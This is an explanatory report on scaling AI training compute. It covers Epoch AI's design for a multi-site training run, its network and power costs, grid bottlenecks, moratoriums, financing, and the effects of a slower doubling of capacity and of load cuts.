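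Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which in 100 days could do about 100 times as much computing as went into Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters that learns from 2,000 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the chips calculate how to adjust every parameter to improve its predictions. This design uses data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model and processes a share of the batch proportional to its computing capacity. The sites then combine their adjustments and apply the same total to every copy.

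The time available for each step depends on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges between sites, but beyond a certain size extra text improves each step very little. Epoch AI estimates that size at 1.1 billion tokens, extrapolating from published research. A run on 2,000 trillion tokens then needs about 1.8 million steps, and fitting them into 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each.

Epoch AI allows 5% of that time, or about 250 milliseconds, for the exchange:

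exchange time = length of the ring × 5 microseconds per km + size of the model ÷ bandwidth

A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre, and the switches at each site add almost no delay. Sending 72 trillion 16-bit numbers at 6 petabits per second takes another 192 milliseconds, for a total of about 216 milliseconds. If the chips sat idle during each exchange, a 100-day run would take less than 5 extra days. Overlapping much of the exchange with computing could shorten the delay.

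A network carrying six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. Laying the fibre would cost about $290 million, and the switches about $120 million. The total of $410 million is small compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

Epoch AI deliberately chose a hard case. Developers now use much of their computing to have models generate text or attempt tasks to learn from, and separate sites can do this work with little communication between them.

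#### Weak points of the design

Power is a weaker part of the plan than the network. The plants have spare capacity because they run mainly at peak times. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could each year. A data centre running beside it all year would take its output when the grid needs it. Several of the plants are in PJM's territory, where the latest auction fell 6.8 GW short. Epoch AI uses the plants as a rough guide to where power might be available, but doubts that they could supply so much. The sites would have to cut their load at the peak or pay for new capacity.

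Splitting the run may not shorten the wait for a connection much either. Epoch AI says that requests above 200 MW take over 55 months, and the average site in its design is more than twice that size. The 55-month figure matches the median wait for power plants in 2023, so it may not apply to data centres at all. Smaller sites still have advantages, because utilities see less risk in a 400 MW customer than in a 10 GW one that might go bankrupt, and even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6–7 GW over long distances.

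The result is also sensitive to the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated well beyond current practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth as large. If the useful size were a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, each step would take 1.2 seconds and the exchange could add 18% to the run instead of 5%. Four times the bandwidth would cut that to about 6%, and the developer could afford it. With batches as small as DeepSeek's, the signal's travel time alone would add 9%, which more fibre would not reduce.

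Spreading the run across 23 sites also complicates the engineering, because every long link can fail and engineers have to save the model's state and schedule work across the sites. A company would need permits in many states and skilled workers at every location. A single campus is safer if training methods change, because it can run any training scheme, including ones that need constant communication.

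Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can. When companies want more than about 10 GW, it expects them to link sites of between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts each. In November 2025, its *What you need to know about AI data centers* predicted that most large training runs would stay at one site for another two years.

#### What companies have done so far

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and EPRI reports that developers have synchronised sites 15–50 miles apart. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training between two data centres about 1,000 km apart. The test used a model with 340 billion parameters, about 1/200 as many as in Epoch AI's design.

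Microsoft has said it wants to train AI across a network of large data centres in distant regions. It has since opened campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which OpenAI also uses. In figures published in June, Epoch AI put their combined computing capacity at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents by the middle of 2026, slightly more than the 1.1 million it expected at Colossus 2, the largest single site.

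The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list should have 9.1 GW of computing equipment between them by the end of 2028, close to the 10 GW in the design, but they serve competing companies. OpenAI is due to use two of them, Fairwater in Wisconsin and the Stargate campus in New Mexico, which will have about 4 GW together. If it had both to itself, it could reach the bottom of the 2030 range two years early. Nobody has publicly shown that a run of that size works when split between sites so far apart.

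### The case that growth will slow

CSIS, a Washington policy institute, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Mills (2026) reports in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* that Goldman Sachs has warned that the grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. Waits for connections, equipment and local approval can add up and slow growth, even if each delay is manageable.

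Epoch AI made a version of this argument in 2025 about all the computing a developer owns. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands. A data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. For $300 billion of computing, chipmakers would have to build new factories, which takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the lead time, and investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. On this reasoning, a developer with $15 billion of computing in 2025 would reach $1 trillion around 2035 instead of 2030.

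Companies have since moved faster than that. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, but it now projects 1,632 MW there in 2028. Investors also haven't waited for proof at each stage. The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026.

Growth slows while waits are getting longer, but long waits alone don't slow it. If every site took five years but companies ordered five years ahead, capacity would still double as often as their orders did. Figures in Works in Progress imply that the median wait for power plants lengthened by about two months a year between 2005 and 2023. If waits for data centres lengthened at that rate and orders doubled every ten months, completed capacity would double every 12 months. Waits for equipment such as transformers have lengthened faster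 recently.

Local refusals are newer and harder to predict. By May 2026 American politicians had proposed at least 18 state bills and 86 local moratoriums, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. The count appears alongside a survey by Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell supplier that gains when developers can't get grid power. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), reports that developers cancelled at least 21 large American projects between July and early November, almost as many as in all of 2025. The incoming governors of Ohio and Georgia have also promised pauses, though Ohio's comes with conditions. Anthropic listed moratoriums as a risk in the prospectus it filed in October.

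Huxiu also considers an extreme case in which the United States stops every data-centre project that has not broken ground. Sites already under construction would still raise American data-centre capacity from about 60 GW to 120–150 GW around 2028, after which growth would stop. Huxiu estimates that "effective" computing, which counts better software as well as more chips, would then grow about sixfold a year instead of 12- to 15-fold. This assumes that chips become twice as efficient every year. If efficiency instead rose by 40% a year, Epoch AI's figure, effective computing would grow about fourfold. A fixed power supply would also force companies to choose between training new models and serving customers (inference), which Huxiu expects to take two-thirds of computing in 2026.

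A nationwide freeze is unlikely, but considering one shows when refusals would matter. Refusals in 2026 and 2027 would have little effect on training runs in 2027, which will use sites that developers are already building. They would mainly reduce the power available for runs from about 2028 onwards, when a single run may need more power than today's sites can supply.

Counts of data-centre construction do not show whether a slowdown has begun. Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?* cites the property firm CBRE, which found 5.99 GW under construction at the end of 2025, down from 6.35 GW a year earlier, the first fall since 2020. Huxiu quotes three other counts for 2026, ranging from 57 to 90 GW. CBRE presumably leaves out most of the giant campuses that AI companies build for themselves, often away from the traditional markets.

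Horton (2026), a former energy official in the British government, points out in *AI is going to run out of power* that American AI data centres would need 500 GW by 2035 if they kept growing tenfold every five years. They would then use more electricity than all American customers buy today. She argues that AI companies would have to invest much more in energy now, because plants and lines take a long time to build. Ostrovsky's case is mostly about this decade, so both could be right.

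### Power, chips and money in 2026

Powered data-centre buildings and AI chips are both scarce, so extra power alone would not let the whole industry grow much faster in 2026 or 2027. CBRE found that only 1.4% of data-centre space in the main American markets was vacant, a record low. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027.

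During an industry-wide shortage of chips or power, a leading developer can still get more computing by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the main developers of frontier models use a minority of the world's AI computing. The rest runs other companies' services, and those companies would have to pay more or use less. Taking a larger share could keep the largest training runs growing for a few years after growth in total capacity slows, provided the extra computing is at sites that the developer can link.

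The evidence on finance is more mixed. The Information, a technology news site, calls capital the primary bottleneck because the data centres needed by 2030 could cost nearly $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) cites Anthropic as a counterexample. The company announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion. About $34.5 billion of that pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, and $15.2 billion pays for buildings with room for 1.43 GW of equipment.

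Most lenders have some protection if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt, and Google gave similar support for the buildings. Investors who lent without Broadcom's support charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the rest, partly because they would be repaid last. Broadcom and Google sell to the industry they are insuring, so they would have to cover losses just as their own sales fell.

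Money probably doesn't limit training runs in 2026, but it could limit a 10 GW run. At $30–50 billion per gigawatt, the sites would cost $300–500 billion, roughly the combined capital investment of the largest technology companies in 2025. Power is a small part of that sum, since even the more expensive on-site gas plants, at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, would cost $50 billion.

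The three limits also differ in how quickly more spending can ease them. Lenders can commit billions within months, but a new chip factory takes four to five years, and a gas plant or power line can take as long. A developer can pay for on-site power instead of relying on the grid, but the IEA expects such plants to supply only 15–27 GW of data centres worldwide by 2030, far less than SemiAnalysis forecasts for the United States alone.

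### If the doubling time slips from 10 to 15 months

If the power of the largest site doubled every 15 months instead of every ten, it would reach 5.3 times today's level after three years (2^(36/15)) instead of 12 times (2^(36/10)). Epoch AI's list of planned sites implies slightly slower growth, with a doubling every 16 months.

| | Doubling every 10 months | Doubling every 15 months |
|---|---|---|
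| Power of the largest site after three years | 12.6 GW | 5.5 GW |
| Date it reaches 10 GW | Summer 2029 | End of 2030 |
| Computing capacity after three years | 33 times today's | 14 times today's |

On the slower path, power would reach 12 times today's level in 54 months, 18 months late. If companies kept ordering at the old pace, waits would have to lengthen by four months every year to slow growth this much. Waits for power plants lengthened at half that rate between 2005 and 2023, but a few statewide pauses on top of the usual delays could slow growth by the same amount.

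Leading AI chips do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, so a site with a fixed power supply could do 2.7 times as much computing after three years if its owner replaced all the chips. In Epoch AI's records, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months and its power every ten months, which implies that computing per unit of power has grown by about 43% a year.

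With 40% yearly efficiency gains, the slower path would double computing capacity about every nine months, compared with every seven on the faster path. It would reach the faster path's three-year total about 11 months late, instead of 18. Across a wider range of chips, however, efficiency has improved by only 26% a year. A company that keeps its old chips gets no benefit from new ones, and replacing them early to save power means writing off equipment that costs far more than the electricity.

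### What load reductions would cost a training run

In EPRI's model, adding 50 GW of flexible load to the existing grid required cuts in about 16 hours a year. A 100-day run would include about four of those hours (16 × 100 ÷ 365). Even if all the chips stopped during them, the run would lose less than 0.2% of its time.

The year's 16 hours of power cuts will cluster in heatwaves and cold spells, so a run from June to September could face nearly all of them, and one in spring might face none. If all 16 hours fell within the run, it would lose 0.7% of its time. In the model, the cuts fall into about seven events, so engineers would also have to restart the run about seven times. If each restart took an hour, training would finish about a day late.

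Power cuts at different times could delay a run spread over 23 sites more than simultaneous cuts would. If the whole run had to stop whenever one site did, it would lose about 100 hours, or four days, if no cuts overlapped, but only four hours if all the sites stopped at once. Software that reassigned a missing site's share of each batch to the other sites would remove most of the difference. A grid operator would prefer cuts at different times, because neighbouring regions could then help each other.

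These losses are tiny compared with the wait for firm power. In three years a developer could finish about ten consecutive 100-day runs, while the largest sites would grow 12-fold on the current trend. The loss remains small at higher loads. In the model, 100 GW of new load requires cuts in 146 hours a year. On average, about 40 of those hours would fall within a 100-day run, and even if all of them did, they would add up to only six days.

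A single 10 GW campus could not count on only 16 hours of power cuts. EPRI's model reached that figure by spreading 50 GW over 16 regions, wherever the grid had room, and it put less than 4 GW in the whole South Atlantic. A 10 GW campus there would need several times the region's spare grid capacity and face far more cuts, unless it had its own power plants. Five 2 GW sites in different regions would fit the existing grid much better, but the developer would then depend on long-distance training, which nobody has shown at that scale.
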